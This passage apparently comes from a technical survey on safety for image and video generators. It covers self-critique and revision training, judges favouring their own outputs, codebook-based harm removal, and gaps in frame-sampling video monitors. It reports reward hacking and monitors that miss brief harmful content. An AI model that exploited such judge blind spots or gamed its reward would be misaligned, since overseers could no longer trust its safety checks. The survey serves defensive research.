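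GPT-5 also scored low, despite having the safest outputs. About 21% of its outputs were unsafe across the seven tasks, so it could have scored nearly 80% by always answering "safe". It probably called many acceptable outputs unsafe, perhaps because it was reacting to the harmful request instead of its own harmless answer.

### Are models lenient towards their own pictures?

BAGEL may have approved the wrong shadow because it judges its own pictures more leniently, or because it approves almost any picture. Telling these explanations apart requires showing a model other models' pictures as well as its own.

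Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*. They had several companies' image editors add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs from car-mounted cameras. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each edit looked real and left the rest of the scene alone. The table gives the percentage of pictures accepted.

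| Maker of the image editor | Accepted by Gemini | Accepted by GPT-4o and Claude (average) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 85.0 | 99.7 | 14.7 |
| Google (Gemini) | 74.4 | 98.1 | 23.7 |
| OpenAI | 62.5 | 97.5 | 35.0 |
| Black Forest Labs (Flux) | 38.1 | 74.8 | 36.7 |

Gemini seems neither lenient nor self-critical when it judges Google's pictures. Ruck and colleagues call it self-critical because it accepted fewer of Google's pictures than the judges did on average, but it was stricter with every developer's edited pictures. Its disagreement with the other two judges was smaller for Google's pictures than for OpenAI's or Flux's, and larger than for Alibaba's.

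The figures for GPT-4o conflict. In one table, it accepted about 86% of OpenAI's pictures, but the 97.5% average of its rate and Claude's is possible only if it accepted at least 95%. Either way, its acceptance rate was at most five points higher than Claude's. So there is no sign of favouritism here, though the judges assessed weather, not safety, and each was a different model from its company's image editor.

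The evidence for favouritism is stronger when the output is wholly or partly text. *EduIllustrate* (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro grade illustrated explanations. GPT-5 scored its own explanations 20.6 points higher than Gemini scored them, and Gemini scored its own 9.2 points higher than GPT-5 did. One judge being more lenient overall can't explain both differences. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models using 1.29 million scores for image captions and found that models tend to favour their own captions and sometimes those of related models.

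This tendency is not universal. Among the 20 language models that judged written answers in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three were close to neutral.

Self-critique matters most when the model's output is wrong. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examined how models judge their own written answers to questions about medical images. Models could favour their own answers even when those were correct, but on average they favoured them more strongly when they were incorrect. This may not hold for pictures that models draw, but if it does, self-critique will be least reliable on the pictures that need it. A direct test would have several unified models judge their own and each other's pictures, with people marking which ones actually broke the policy.

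Using another model as the critic removes favouritism but not necessarily the errors. Bhatnagar's report on best-of-sixteen selection includes a follow-up with two more VLM judges, one larger and one from a different family. Like the original judge, both passed far more of the wrong pictures selected by a VLM than of the wrong pictures from the trained generator. The VLM had selected those pictures but not drawn them, so this is not favouritism towards its own drawings. Different VLMs seem to miss some of the same errors, and a program that keeps the picture a VLM rates highest will collect pictures with those errors.

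Training can also create leniency. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) examines unified models trained with their own verdicts as the reward. The same parameters draw the pictures and judge them, so an update meant to improve the drawing can also change the judgement. The battlefield paintings might start passing because the model has stopped painting wounds or because it has stopped recognising them, and the reward would rise either way. Some earlier methods avoid this by freezing the part of the model that judges, or by collecting all its verdicts before training starts.

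## Can a model learn to repair its own images, and does this extend to safety?

BAGEL, the open unified model that approved a picture with the wrong shadow, can draw, read and edit pictures, so it has every part that critique-and-revise needs, but it doesn't routinely find and fix faults. Fan and colleagues trained this behavior with a method called UMM-Reflection. Their task was to follow prompts exactly, for example to draw a clock below a television. Although the task had nothing to do with safety, it is good evidence on whether a generator can learn the loop that Bai and colleagues ran with a chatbot.

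### Training on whole sequences of revisions

BAGEL first generates an image from the prompt. It then receives the prompt, the image and everything it has written so far, and writes a reflection that ends with either one editing instruction or "done". If there is an instruction, BAGEL generates a revised image and reflects again, up to three times.

BAGEL couldn't yet produce good examples of this, so Fan and colleagues used other models to create demonstrations. GPT-5.5 turned each request into a list of checkable requirements, inspected each picture, and wrote a reflection that proposed one edit at a time. Qwen-Image drew the first picture and Qwen-Image-Edit made the changes. The researchers kept 29,529 sequences, of which 9,000 start with a picture that is already right, 8,645 show a real fault and its repair, and the rest build a complicated picture in planned stages. BAGEL then learned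 to imitate both the reflections and the edited pictures.

Reinforcement learning came next, using 3,000 prompts. For each prompt, BAGEL drew one picture and ran 16 separate sequences of revisions from it. Since all 16 start from the same picture, none can score well just because of a lucky first draft. A verifier, built on GenEval's object detector, gave every picture a score $q$. The score is 1 if the picture meets the whole request, and otherwise lies below 0.5, depending on how much of the request it meets. The reward for a sequence is

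$$R=q_{\text{final}}+0.3\,G+0.3\,(G-g_{\max})-0.5\,L-0.5\,s.$$

Here $G$ is the sum of the improvements in $q$ from one picture to the next, $g_{\max}$ is the largest single improvement, and $L$ is the sum of the drops. The last term, $s$, is 1 if the model stops at a picture that the verifier rejects, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the request is for a red car and an orange potted plant, and the first picture scores 0.25. One sequence of edits raises the score to 0.4 and then to 1, for a reward of $1+0.3\times0.75+0.3\times0.15=1.27$. Another reaches 1 with its first edit, drops to 0.4 with its second, and stops. Its reward is $0.4+0.3\times0.75-0.5\times0.6-0.5$, or about $-0.18$.

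As in Flow-GRPO, UMM-Reflection compares each reward with the others in its group to get an advantage, then applies that advantage to the whole sequence of text and pictures. If a reflection led to a good picture, training makes both the reflection and the picture more probable. Comparing 16 options separately at each of the three rounds would instead take $16^3=4{,}096$ sequences per prompt.

### What the training changed

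The table shows results on GenEval's 553 prompts, as percentages except in the last column. The repair rate is the share of faulty first pictures that end up correct. The damage rate is the share of correct first pictures that end up faulty.

| Version of BAGEL | First picture correct | Final picture correct | Repair rate | Damage rate | Edits per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, one picture | 71 | 71 | – | – | 0 |
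| Unmodified, made to revise three times | 71 | 77 | 27.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Supervised training on demonstrations | 70 | 72 | 20.6 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| Then reinforcement learning, image part only | 71 | 73 | 22.8 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning, text part only | 71 | 78 | 49.4 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning, both parts | 73 | 84 | 64.9 | 8.8 | 3.0 |

The first pictures hardly improved, so nearly all of the gain comes from revising them. The fully trained model fixed 100 of 154 faulty pictures and broke 35 of 399 correct ones. Training on the demonstrations alone left BAGEL worse at repairs than the unmodified model was when made to revise three times.

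Training only the text part recovered about half of the gain from reinforcement learning, while training only the image part achieved very little, because better drawing doesn't help much when the instructions are poor. In a further test, Fan and colleagues kept the faulty picture, the image part and the random noise fixed, and changed only the instructions. Instructions from the supervised model repaired 21% of pictures, and those from the fully trained model repaired 48%. Instructions that mechanically spelled out every requirement repaired 28%, so the fully trained model had learned something more useful than restating the request.

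Training did not make BAGEL much better at telling correct pictures from faulty ones. The researchers trained a simple readout of BAGEL's internal activity to predict whether the verifier would accept a picture. The readout's score is the chance that it ranks a correct picture above a faulty one, so guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.80 on the unmodified model, 0.81 after supervised training and 0.82 after reinforcement learning. The same kind of readout on features from CLIP scored only 0.55. This fits AlphaGRPO's pilot study, in which BAGEL found a fault only after being told that there was one.

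The model could also already make most of the repairs early in reinforcement learning. At that stage, a single sequence fixed a faulty training picture 23% of the time, but at least one of the 16 sequences did so for 78% of the pictures. Late in training, these figures were 70% and 97%. Bhatnagar found much the same with Flow-GRPO, where training mostly made rare successes common.

The detector behind the reward also scores GenEval, so part of the gain could come from learning the detector's quirks. That can't explain all of it, because the model also improved from 0.55 to 0.74 on WISE, a test of world knowledge that GPT-4o scores. But revision didn't improve counting, with 67.5% of pictures correct both before and after. In one case, BAGEL drew four giraffes as requested, counted three, and generated an instruction to add another. It kept counting three until the picture contained five.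 More rounds of revision don't help when the model misreads the picture the same way each time.

A stronger external critic did not solve this. When GPT-5.5 wrote the criticism and unmodified BAGEL made the edits, the score reached 79%. GPT-5.5 accepted 67 of the 163 faulty first images without requesting changes, although the detector may have wrongly marked some of those as faulty. BAGEL's edits corrected 45 of the other 96.

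### When revision makes things worse

The fully trained model used all three edits on every test prompt, including the easiest ones, which ask for a single object. All 80 first pictures for those prompts were correct, but four were wrong after revision.

Whether a loop like this helps depends on how good the pictures were to begin with. Let $p$ be the share that is already good, $r$ the repair rate and $d$ the damage rate. Revision fixes a share $(1-p)r$ of all pictures and spoils a share $pd$, so it helps only if

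$$(1-p)\,r>p\,d,\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad p<\frac{r}{r+d}.$$

With $r=0.649$ and $d=0.088$, the limit is 88%. Fan and colleagues' model started at 73%. Revision fixed 17.5% of all pictures and spoiled 6.4%, raising the model to 84%. If an image service already produced safe pictures 99% of the time, revision at the same rates would fix 0.6% of all pictures and spoil 8.7%, lowering the share of safe pictures to about 91%.

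These rates are borrowed from GenEval and serve only as an illustration. On GenEval, an edit spoils a picture by losing an object or putting it in the wrong place. An edit meant to remove a wound would seldom add a new one, so the damage rate for safety is probably lower than 8.8%. But if 99% of a service's images are already safe and the repair rate is 0.649, the damage rate must be below 0.7% for the edits to improve safety overall. Even perfect repairs would raise that limit only to 1%. An edit can also keep a battlefield image safe but remove the horses that the user asked for, and a safety score wouldn't count that as damage.

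The share of pictures that are safe before revision also depends on who writes the prompts. Before any filter, 22% of the pictures that Images 2.0 made in instant mode for OpenAI's adversarial prompts were unsafe. At the borrowed rates, revision would raise the safe share from 78% to 85%. Ordinary users mostly ask for harmless things, so for them the same loop would mainly revise pictures that were already safe.

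The obvious remedy is to revise only the pictures that a critic flags. Suppose the critic flags 90% of unsafe pictures and 5% of safe ones, and the borrowed repair and damage rates apply to whatever it flags. The effective repair rate is then 58% and the effective damage rate 0.44%, so the service's share of safe pictures rises from 99% to 99.1%. This gain depends almost entirely on the critic rarely flagging safe pictures.

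Fan and colleagues tried to teach their model when to stop editing by adding a bonus for stopping at a correct picture and a penalty for editing one. The model learned to stop too soon. It accepted 112 faulty pictures, and its final score was 79%, compared with 82% for the ordinary reward after the same amount of training. The ordinary reward favors stopping only if the model is certain that the picture is right, while the bonus favors stopping as soon as the picture is more likely right than wrong. A safety version would need a threshold between these two, and each picture it wrongly accepted would be a violation that reaches the user.

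### Learning from the model's own judgements

Unlike UMM-Reflection, UniCorn, from Han, Fang and colleagues (2026; a different team from GrOCE's), needs no outside verifier during training. BAGEL writes 5,000 prompts, generates eight images for each, and scores every image from 0 to 10 against written criteria, giving its reasons before the score. It then trains on the best images and on three kinds of exercise made from the rest of the material: describing the best image, predicting the score it gave, and producing the better image when given a worse one and its criticism.

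The GenEval score rose from 78% to 82%. Fan and colleagues report a lower score for the unmodified model because they used smaller images and reworded the prompts. Using a much larger outside model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to generate the training data instead helped little, raising one prompt-following score from 73.8 to 74.4 and lowering the WISE score from 55 to 54.

The model needed the exercises to keep its ability to judge pictures. When Han and colleagues trained BAGEL on the best pictures alone, its prompt-following still improved slightly, but its score on MME, a test of image understanding, fell from 1,685 to 311. With the exercises included, the score was 1,660. A developer who trained a unified model only on its own safe pictures, and checked only the pictures it generated, might therefore not notice that it could no longer judge them.

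Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *UniEvo-VL*, use criticism in a way that resembles Constitutional AI's first stage, which trained the assistant on revised answers and left out the critiques. The generator is Qwen-Image, and a fixed VLM from the related Qwen-VL family inspects each draft. This is a looser kind of self-judgement than UniCorn's, because the critic is a separate model that training doesn't change. If the critic finds a fault, it writes a revised prompt $\tilde p$ to correct it. A "teacher" copy of the generator receives the revised prompt, while the "student" receives only the original prompt $p$. At several of the early, noisy steps, training reduces the difference between their predictions for the same unfinished picture $x$:

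$$\|\,v_{\text{student}}(x,p)-v_{\text{teacher}}(x,\tilde p)\,\|^2$$

In the battlefield example, the original prompt might mention "fallen soldiers" and the revised one "fallen soldiers in intact uniforms". The student would learn to treat the first phrase as if it were the second. It would then need neither a critic nor a second drawing, so no revision could damage a finished picture.

The method raised the GenEval score from 74.7% to 80.8%. The score reached 81.8% when the researchers discarded every revised prompt whose picture the critic still rejected, and 88.2% with a stronger critic, GPT-5.6-Luna, and no such check. The check mattered more for drawing legible text, where it raised the score from 77.1% to 79.0%. Without it, the score fell to 76.1%, so bad advice from the critic can evidently make the generator worse.

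Even without a revision loop, the method made some results worse. Scores rose a great deal on prompts that the original model had handled badly, but fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100 on those it had handled well. Some of both changes may be chance, because Wu and colleagues grouped the prompts by the original model's scores, and unusually high or low scores tend to move back toward the average when the images are generated again. But the training also skips drafts that the critic accepts, so nothing in it directly protects what the generator already does well.

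### A direct test on safety

*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) applies self-judgement to harmful content in autoregressive unified models such as Janus-Pro. In these models, each visual token stands for a patch of the picture and has a vector in a table called the codebook. After choosing a token, the model looks up its vector and uses it to predict the next token. The paper's method, Safe-CB, edits only the codebook.

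The model first generates images from prompts that share one kind of harm, such as violence. It then judges which of these images are harmful. For each harmful image, it changes the prompt as little as possible to make it safe, then generates a safe counterpart.

The next step is to find what separates the harmful pictures from the safe ones. For pair $i$, let $F_i^u$ hold the codebook vectors of the harmful picture's tokens, one per row, and $F_i^s$ those of the safe picture. The program averages the differences over all $n$ pairs:

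$$E=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(F_i^u-F_i^s\big)$$

The two pictures in a pair may have different layouts, so a single difference contains a lot of irrelevant detail. The average should cancel much of that and keep what the harmful pictures have in common. A singular value decomposition, $E=U\Sigma V^{T}$, then ranks directions by how much of $E$ they account for. The program collects the top $k$ directions in a matrix $V_k$ and removes them from every vector in the codebook $W$:

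$$P=V_kV_k^{T},\qquad W_{\text{proj}}=W(I-P)$$

This follows the paper's algorithm, which differs slightly from the formula in its main text. Setting $k=8$ gave the best compromise between safety and quality. To cover several kinds of harm, the program puts the directions for each side by side in $V_k$.

Removing whole directions spoils harmless pictures too, so the last step fine-tunes the codebook on safe pictures. The program learns a correction $\Delta$ and restricts it to directions that $E$ hardly uses. If $V_{\text{null}}$ contains those directions, then

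$$Q=V_{\text{null}}V_{\text{null}}^{T},\qquad W_{\text{safe}}=W_{\text{proj}}+\Delta Q.$$

Suppose each vector has two numbers and the harmful direction is $(1,0)$. Removing that direction changes the vector for a patch of dark red cloth from $(0.8,0.6)$ to $(0,0.6)$. Fine-tuning could then move it to $(0,0.9)$, but it can never restore the first number, so the repair cannot bring the harm back. The cloth's vector also permanently loses whatever it had in common with a wound's, which is the same side effect that SAFREE had on "bandage".

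The model repeats the procedure with 100 more pairs each time. The table shows the percentage of images that detectors flagged. All the tests seem to use Janus-Pro-1B and I2P prompts.

| Rounds | Pairs used | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm | Shocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.8 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 53.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 6.6 | 29.4 | 30.9 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 200 | 4.6 | 22.9 | 24.9 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 300 | 4.1 | 20.5 | 22.5 | 32.3 |
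| 5 | 500 | 4.1 | 20.2 | 22.2 | 32.6 |
| One removal | 300 | 4.7 | 23.5 | 24.4 | 34.5 |

Three rounds roughly halved the pictures flagged for violence and reduced those flagged for sexual content by more, but further rounds brought almost no improvement. Splitting the 300 pairs across rounds worked slightly better than using them all at once. The method gave similar reductions on five other models. Harmless pictures were only slightly worse once fine-tuning was done. TIFA fell from 79.3 to 75.2 after the removal step and recovered to 78.9.

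The model chose the training examples, but NudeNet and Q16 graded the final pictures, so the measured improvement isn't based only on the model's own judgement. However, these detectors agreed with people less often than the unified model did. On 500 generated pictures, the model agreed with people 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the category, and the detectors 68% to 83%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52 to 0.64 for the model and 0.47 to 0.54 for the detectors. The detectors performed worst on violence, so the true fall could be much larger or smaller than the measured fall from 40% to 20%.

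This is a better result for self-judgement than UniSAFE's, where most models agreed with outside judges on only about 60% of their own outputs. Plain violence and nudity are probably easier to judge than UniSAFE's cases, many of which are harmful only in combination. Safe-CB's results on subtler content are consistent with this. Replacing the model's labels with human labels made no difference for pornography, but lowered the rate for hate speech from 12% to 10% and for fraud from 17% to 14%. The paper acknowledges that wrong labels can carry over from one round to the next.

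Safe-CB also learned a broad category rather than a rule. A codebook built from prompts about violence reduced the share of images flagged from 61% to 47% on prompts about blood, and from 45% to 32% on prompts about weapons. The paper presents this as a success because the method worked on harms it hadn't been shown. But for a service that allows muskets and prohibits open wounds, some of the drop on weapons prompts would be over-blocking.

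Safe-CB does not revise images. The finished model generates each one once, without looking at the result. The experiment supports the claim that a unified model can label its own unsafe images well enough to train on them, at least for obvious harms. It includes no repair or damage rate, so it doesn't show whether the same model could remove a wound from a painting.

### Why counting objects is easier

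UMM-Reflection's training worked because a program could check every picture against a definite request. If someone asks for a clock below a television, a detector can find both objects and compare their positions, and the answer is the same for every user. The detector can also give partial credit when only one object appears, which rewards the model for progress.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *OmniGen2*, tried both kinds of reward on one unified model. Training on GenEval's checks raised its GenEval score from 78% to 94%. But they found what they regard as reward hacking when they added HPSv3, a learned model of human preferences, to training on image editing. The edited pictures' score for visual quality rose from 7.95 to 8.22 out of 10, while their score for following the instruction fell from 7.30 to 6.87.

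A safety judge is closer to the preference model than to the detector. Even PolicyShiftGuard was right only 78% of the time in Song and colleagues' tests, and reinforcement learning would reward the generator for producing any wound that such a judge overlooks. Language models have a similar problem. *SIGMA* (2026), which trains them on their own judgements of how well they follow a written specification, starts from the observation that alignment is much harder to verify than coding or mathematics.

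A model can also satisfy a safety rule by leaving out requested content, which would fail on GenEval. For example, an empty field complies with a ban on open wounds but not with a request for four giraffes. The reward would need a second check that the fallen soldiers, smoke and horses are still in the image. A verifier like GenEval's could do much of that, so this half of the problem is easier.

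Faulty drafts for training would also be harder to obtain for safety. BAGEL failed more than a quarter of GenEval's prompts, which gave the training plenty to repair. A reasonably safe generator rarely fails on ordinary prompts, so the developer would have to use adversarial prompts to produce unsafe images in bulk. That may be acceptable for painted wounds, but not for child sexual abuse images, because making them is itself harmful.

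The approach might still work for a narrow rule, such as one against open wounds in battlefield paintings. People could label several thousand of these paintings for open wounds, including many with sashes, bandages and spilled wine, and a developer could train a detector on the labels to use as the verifier. Fan and colleagues' method could then run with a heavier penalty for changing an acceptable picture. The test set should consist mostly of paintings that already comply, as they would in a real service, and people should count both the wounds revision removed and the good paintings it spoiled.

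## What changes when the output is a video?

A detector for open wounds in battlefield paintings has to judge one picture per request. A ten-second battlefield video at 24 frames per second contains 240 pictures, along with gunfire, music and perhaps a narrator. Any frame can break the policy, and so can the sound or the order of events. Real people are also easier to impersonate, because a video can copy a person's voice and movements as well as their face. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes safeguards for video generators as far less developed than those for language models.

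### Harm that no single frame shows

Suppose a clip shows a soldier pulling a drowning man out of a river. Played backwards, it shows the soldier pushing him under the water. Both versions contain the same frames, so a monitor that scores each frame separately and takes the average or the maximum gives them the same score. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples in which every frame looks unremarkable, such as a hand reaching toward a stove or a crowd closing around a person.

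The policy also has to change, because a ban on open wounds and severed limbs covers what a single frame can show. It wouldn't cover a video in which a soldier raises a musket at a kneeling prisoner, a cloud of smoke appears, and the prisoner is then lying still, because no frame contains a visible injury. To prohibit executions, the service needs a rule about the event itself and a critic that can follow an event across frames.

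Many generators can also animate an uploaded picture, so harm can come from the picture and the prompt together. A photograph of a man standing on a bridge railing and the words "he takes one step forward" may each be acceptable alone, but together they could produce a video of him falling. *ConceptGuard* (2025) looks for this combined risk, and *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tests five generators that start from a picture.

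### What a monitor misses by sampling

Inspecting every frame takes a lot of computation, so some monitors check only a few. *T2VShield* (2025), a defence for video generators, runs an image classifier on randomly chosen frames. It also turns the video into a written description and checks that.

Suppose an open wound is visible for half a second of a ten-second clip, and the monitor checks ten frames at random times, an average of one per second. Each check has a 5% chance of landing on the wound. The chance that all ten miss it is

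$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60.$$

Suppose a ten-second video contains half a second of harmful content, and a monitor checks it at ten independently chosen random times. The monitor would miss the harmful content about 60% of the time, even if its classifier never made a mistake. It would need 59 random checks to bring the miss rate below 5%. Evenly spaced checks work better. Checking once every second would miss half of such events, and checking every half second would miss none.

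Cao and colleagues cite a general result that a monitor sampling $k$ of a clip's $N$ frames has at most a $kd/N$ chance of catching a burst of $d$ frames. Here, with 10 frames sampled from a 240-frame clip and a 12-frame burst, the limit is $10\times12/240=0.5$. Evenly spaced sampling reaches this limit, but random sampling falls short of it.

Checking more frames also produces more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless frame in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will flag 1% of harmless clips when it checks ten frames and 21% when it checks all 240. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the errors would tend to cluster and the real figure would be lower. A developer still can't assume a threshold tuned on single pictures will suit video.

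### The safeguards around Sora 2

OpenAI's Sora 2, released in September 2025, generated video with synchronised sound. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks before and after generation. Classifiers first inspected the prompt, including any uploaded picture, and could block the request. After generation, the system checked the clip's frames, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene. Classifiers for child sexual abuse material could then block the clip, as could a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies, much like the monitor for its image products.

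The scene description is probably the most useful of these for detecting harm that spans several frames, since a sentence can describe a soldier shooting a prisoner. But it helps only if the model that writes it recognises the shooting. A transcript records a narrator's words but doesn't identify whose voice is used, and it may leave out a scream.

To test the checks on finished clips, OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts from red-teamers (people who try to make a system misbehave). It ran the prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the generator (one without the usual safety training). The table restates the results as error rates.

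| Category | Unsafe clips missed (%) | Harmless clips blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Self-harm | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| Violence and gore | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2 | 0.9 |

The last column measures over-blocking. The self-harm figures suggest a deliberately strict threshold, with the fewest misses and the most false alarms.

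When unsafe clips are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked clips are harmless. Suppose one clip in a thousand contains prohibited gore. Out of 100,000 clips, the checks would stop 95 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 3,000 harmless ones. The harmless clips in OpenAI's test were probably more borderline than ordinary ones, so fewer would be blocked in practice, but they could still make up most of the blocked clips.

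### Consent to a likeness

A classifier can't tell from a clip whether the person in it agreed to appear. Sora 2 addressed this by letting users record their own face and voice as a "cameo", later renamed a "character", and choose who could use it. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says they could also withdraw permission at any time and see every video made with their likeness, including other people's unpublished drafts. A stricter setting limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance.

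At launch, OpenAI blocked videos of other real people and restricted uploads of photographs that showed them. By March 2026, it let users animate photographs of family and friends if the users declared that the people shown had consented. This is much weaker protection, because the person who might be harmed no longer has to do anything for the video to be made. To compensate, OpenAI applied stricter filters to these clips than to those made with characters, and put watermarks on every shared copy.

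According to the same account, OpenAI made its content policies for Sora stricter than those for images because of Sora's realism, motion and sound. The system also blocked attempts to imitate living musicians. OpenAI acknowledges that "perfect protections are difficult" for audio.

### Which generators are operating now

Sora is no longer one of them. On 24 March 2026, a day after OpenAI published that account, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI would close the app and that the app had been using a lot of computing power. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app closed on 26 April, and the company set developers' access to end on 24 September. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that Sora may return.

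Google, ByteDance, Kuaishou and Runway all have competing video generators. In November, Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which generates and edits 15-second clips (Nangia, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 makes 30-second clips with sound. It accepts up to 30 pictures, 10 videos and 10 audio recordings as references (ByteDance Seed, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*, 2026), so a check of all the inputs together may have to cover 50 files and a prompt. Kuaishou launched Kling 3.0 in February, and Runway offers Gen-4.5 on its paid plans (Runway, 2025).

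gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) summarises a ranking in which a model with downloadable weights is among the top three for quality. Its users can leave out any filter, just as they can with open image generators.

Google has published little safety information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May for the first Omni model, lists filtered training videos, filters on the product, testing by people and programs, and an invisible watermark called SynthID. It gives no rates for missed violations or false alarms. It does disclose that Google held back the model's ability to change what a person in an existing video says. Google DeepMind dates the card for the 1.2 model to 5 November.

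In February, ByteDance also suspended Seedance 2.0's ability to depict real people, according to DoNews' *视频AI*, a list of Chinese technology headlines. The suspension followed complaints about realistic videos of celebrities, including the actor Stephen Chow.

### Measuring unsafe video

*T2VSafetyBench* (2024) was an early attempt to test the safety of video generators. It covered 12 aspects, including risks that arise over the course of a video, with prompts from real users, language models and automated attacks. No generator was best on every aspect, and the more usable ones tended to be less safe. GPT-4's judgements generally agreed well with manual reviews, which made automated testing look feasible.

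The benchmark from Cao and colleagues is more demanding because it measures *when* a defence acts. They studied Self-Forcing, a generator that releases a clip in short chunks while still making the rest. Checking the finished clip would be too late, because the viewer has already watched it, so they count "exposure", the number of harmful frames released before the defence stops the stream.

The full set has 1,597 clips in four categories of harm, and the main comparison uses 599. Each clip has 81 frames and lasts about five seconds. Five automatic detectors, including a video-language model, classify chunks as harmful or harmless. In the table, exposure is the average number of harmful frames shown per unsafe request. The last column is the number of frames a detector had to inspect in each harmless clip.

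| Defence | Exposure | Harmless clips interrupted (%) | Frames inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Image moderator, 2 frames per second | 12.10 | 0.9 | 11.0 |
| Image moderator, 16 frames per second | 9.36 | 1.3 | 80.3 |
| Video-language model on every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8 | 80.1 |
| Video-language model on selected chunks | 2.35 | 0.4 | 5.3 |

Inspecting almost every frame with an image moderator still left more than nine harmful frames, so denser sampling solves only part of the problem. The video-language model did far better on about the same number of frames, but its lead may be partly circular because it is also one of the five detectors that define harm. When 50 people checked the detectors' results, they found that 96% of the flagged chunks were harmful, but that the detectors had missed 17% of the harmful chunks. Real exposure is therefore probably somewhat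 higher than the table shows.

The last row shows how to reduce the computation a VLM judge needs. A small network reads the generator's internal activity for each chunk before the decoder turns it into pixels, and scores how likely the chunk is to be harmful. The VLM judge inspects the decoded frames only if the score is above a threshold, and then either releases the chunk or stops the stream.

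To set the threshold, the researchers run the small network on harmless clips and record each clip's highest score. With 99 clips and a target of 10%, the threshold would be the 90th lowest score. At most 10% of similar harmless clips should then trigger an inspection. Inspecting the same number of chunks at random left 37.20 harmful frames, so the small network selected chunks better than chance.

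A filter on the prompt alone left no harmful frames in this test, but only because every unsafe prompt named the harmful content it requested. Cao and colleagues also wrote 509 requests with unsafe intentions that never name the harm. The filter blocked 22% of these and 21% of plainly innocent requests about risky subjects. The detectors found harm in 21% of the clips from the unsafe requests and 24% of those from the innocent ones. For requests like these, it is very hard to predict from the prompt whether the video will be safe.

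### Erasing a concept from every frame

Concept erasure has a problem in video that it doesn't have in single pictures. An erased object can be absent from most of a clip and reappear for a few frames. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FADE* (not the Li teams behind TICoE and T2ISafety), measure this with a "reactivation gap". If $s_f$ is a classifier's confidence that frame $f$ shows the concept, and the clip has $F$ frames, then

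$$\text{gap}=\max_f s_f-\frac1F\sum_{f=1}^{F}s_f .$$

Suppose a wound appears with confidence 0.9 in four frames of an 81-frame clip and 0.01 in the rest. The gap between the peak and the average is 0.85, but the average alone is only 0.05, which could be mistaken for a successful erasure. At 16 frames per second, the wound is on screen for a quarter of a second.

FADE begins with a calculation like UCE's, which redirects the concept's keys and values to something harmless. This leaves the concept largely visible, so the researchers then train a LoRA for each concept. Its correction can vary in strength with the position in the clip and the denoising step. Training uses negative guidance, as ESD does, with an extra penalty on the frames where the concept shows most strongly, because an average over all frames would mask a few bad ones.

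The researchers erased 16 concepts at once from Wan2.1, an open video generator with 1.3 billion parameters: ten objects, five painters' styles and nudity. The table covers only nine of the objects because the generator couldn't draw the tenth even before the erasure. FVD is the video counterpart of FID, and lower is better.

| Method | Erased object recognised (%) | FVD on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
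| Unmodified model | 77.8 | 147.3 |
| T2VUnlearning | 65.7 | 215.8 |
| Refusal vector | 60.1 | 184.9 |
| SAFREE | 52.6 | 213.1 |
| VideoEraser | 15.5 | 203.4 |
| FADE | 4.9 | 158.8 |

*T2VUnlearning* (2025) fine-tunes the generator against prompts that name the concept, while a refusal vector removes one direction from the generator's weights. SAFREE and VideoEraser intervene during generation without changing the weights. FADE leads by a large margin, but the test suits it well because researchers had previously evaluated the other methods on one concept or category at a time.

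The 4.9% is also an average over frames, the measure that Li and colleagues criticise, so by itself it can't show whether the erased objects still appear briefly. Their better evidence comes from removing the adjustment for position in the clip, which barely changed the average but tripled the reactivation gap.

FADE activates a concept's LoRA only when the prompt's words are similar enough to the concept. It had the lowest attack success rate of the methods tested on four sets of attacks, so the matching is reasonably robust to rewording. But if a prompt produces a wound without mentioning anything like one, FADE would probably apply only the initial calculation, which is too weak by itself.

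### Revising a clip

Critique-and-revise looks practical for short clips under rules about visible things, as long as the program edits the draft instead of generating a new one. Repeated generation is expensive. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) gives Google's price as about $0.07 per second of video at 720p. A ten-second draft and three complete revisions would cost about $2.80, not counting the critic.

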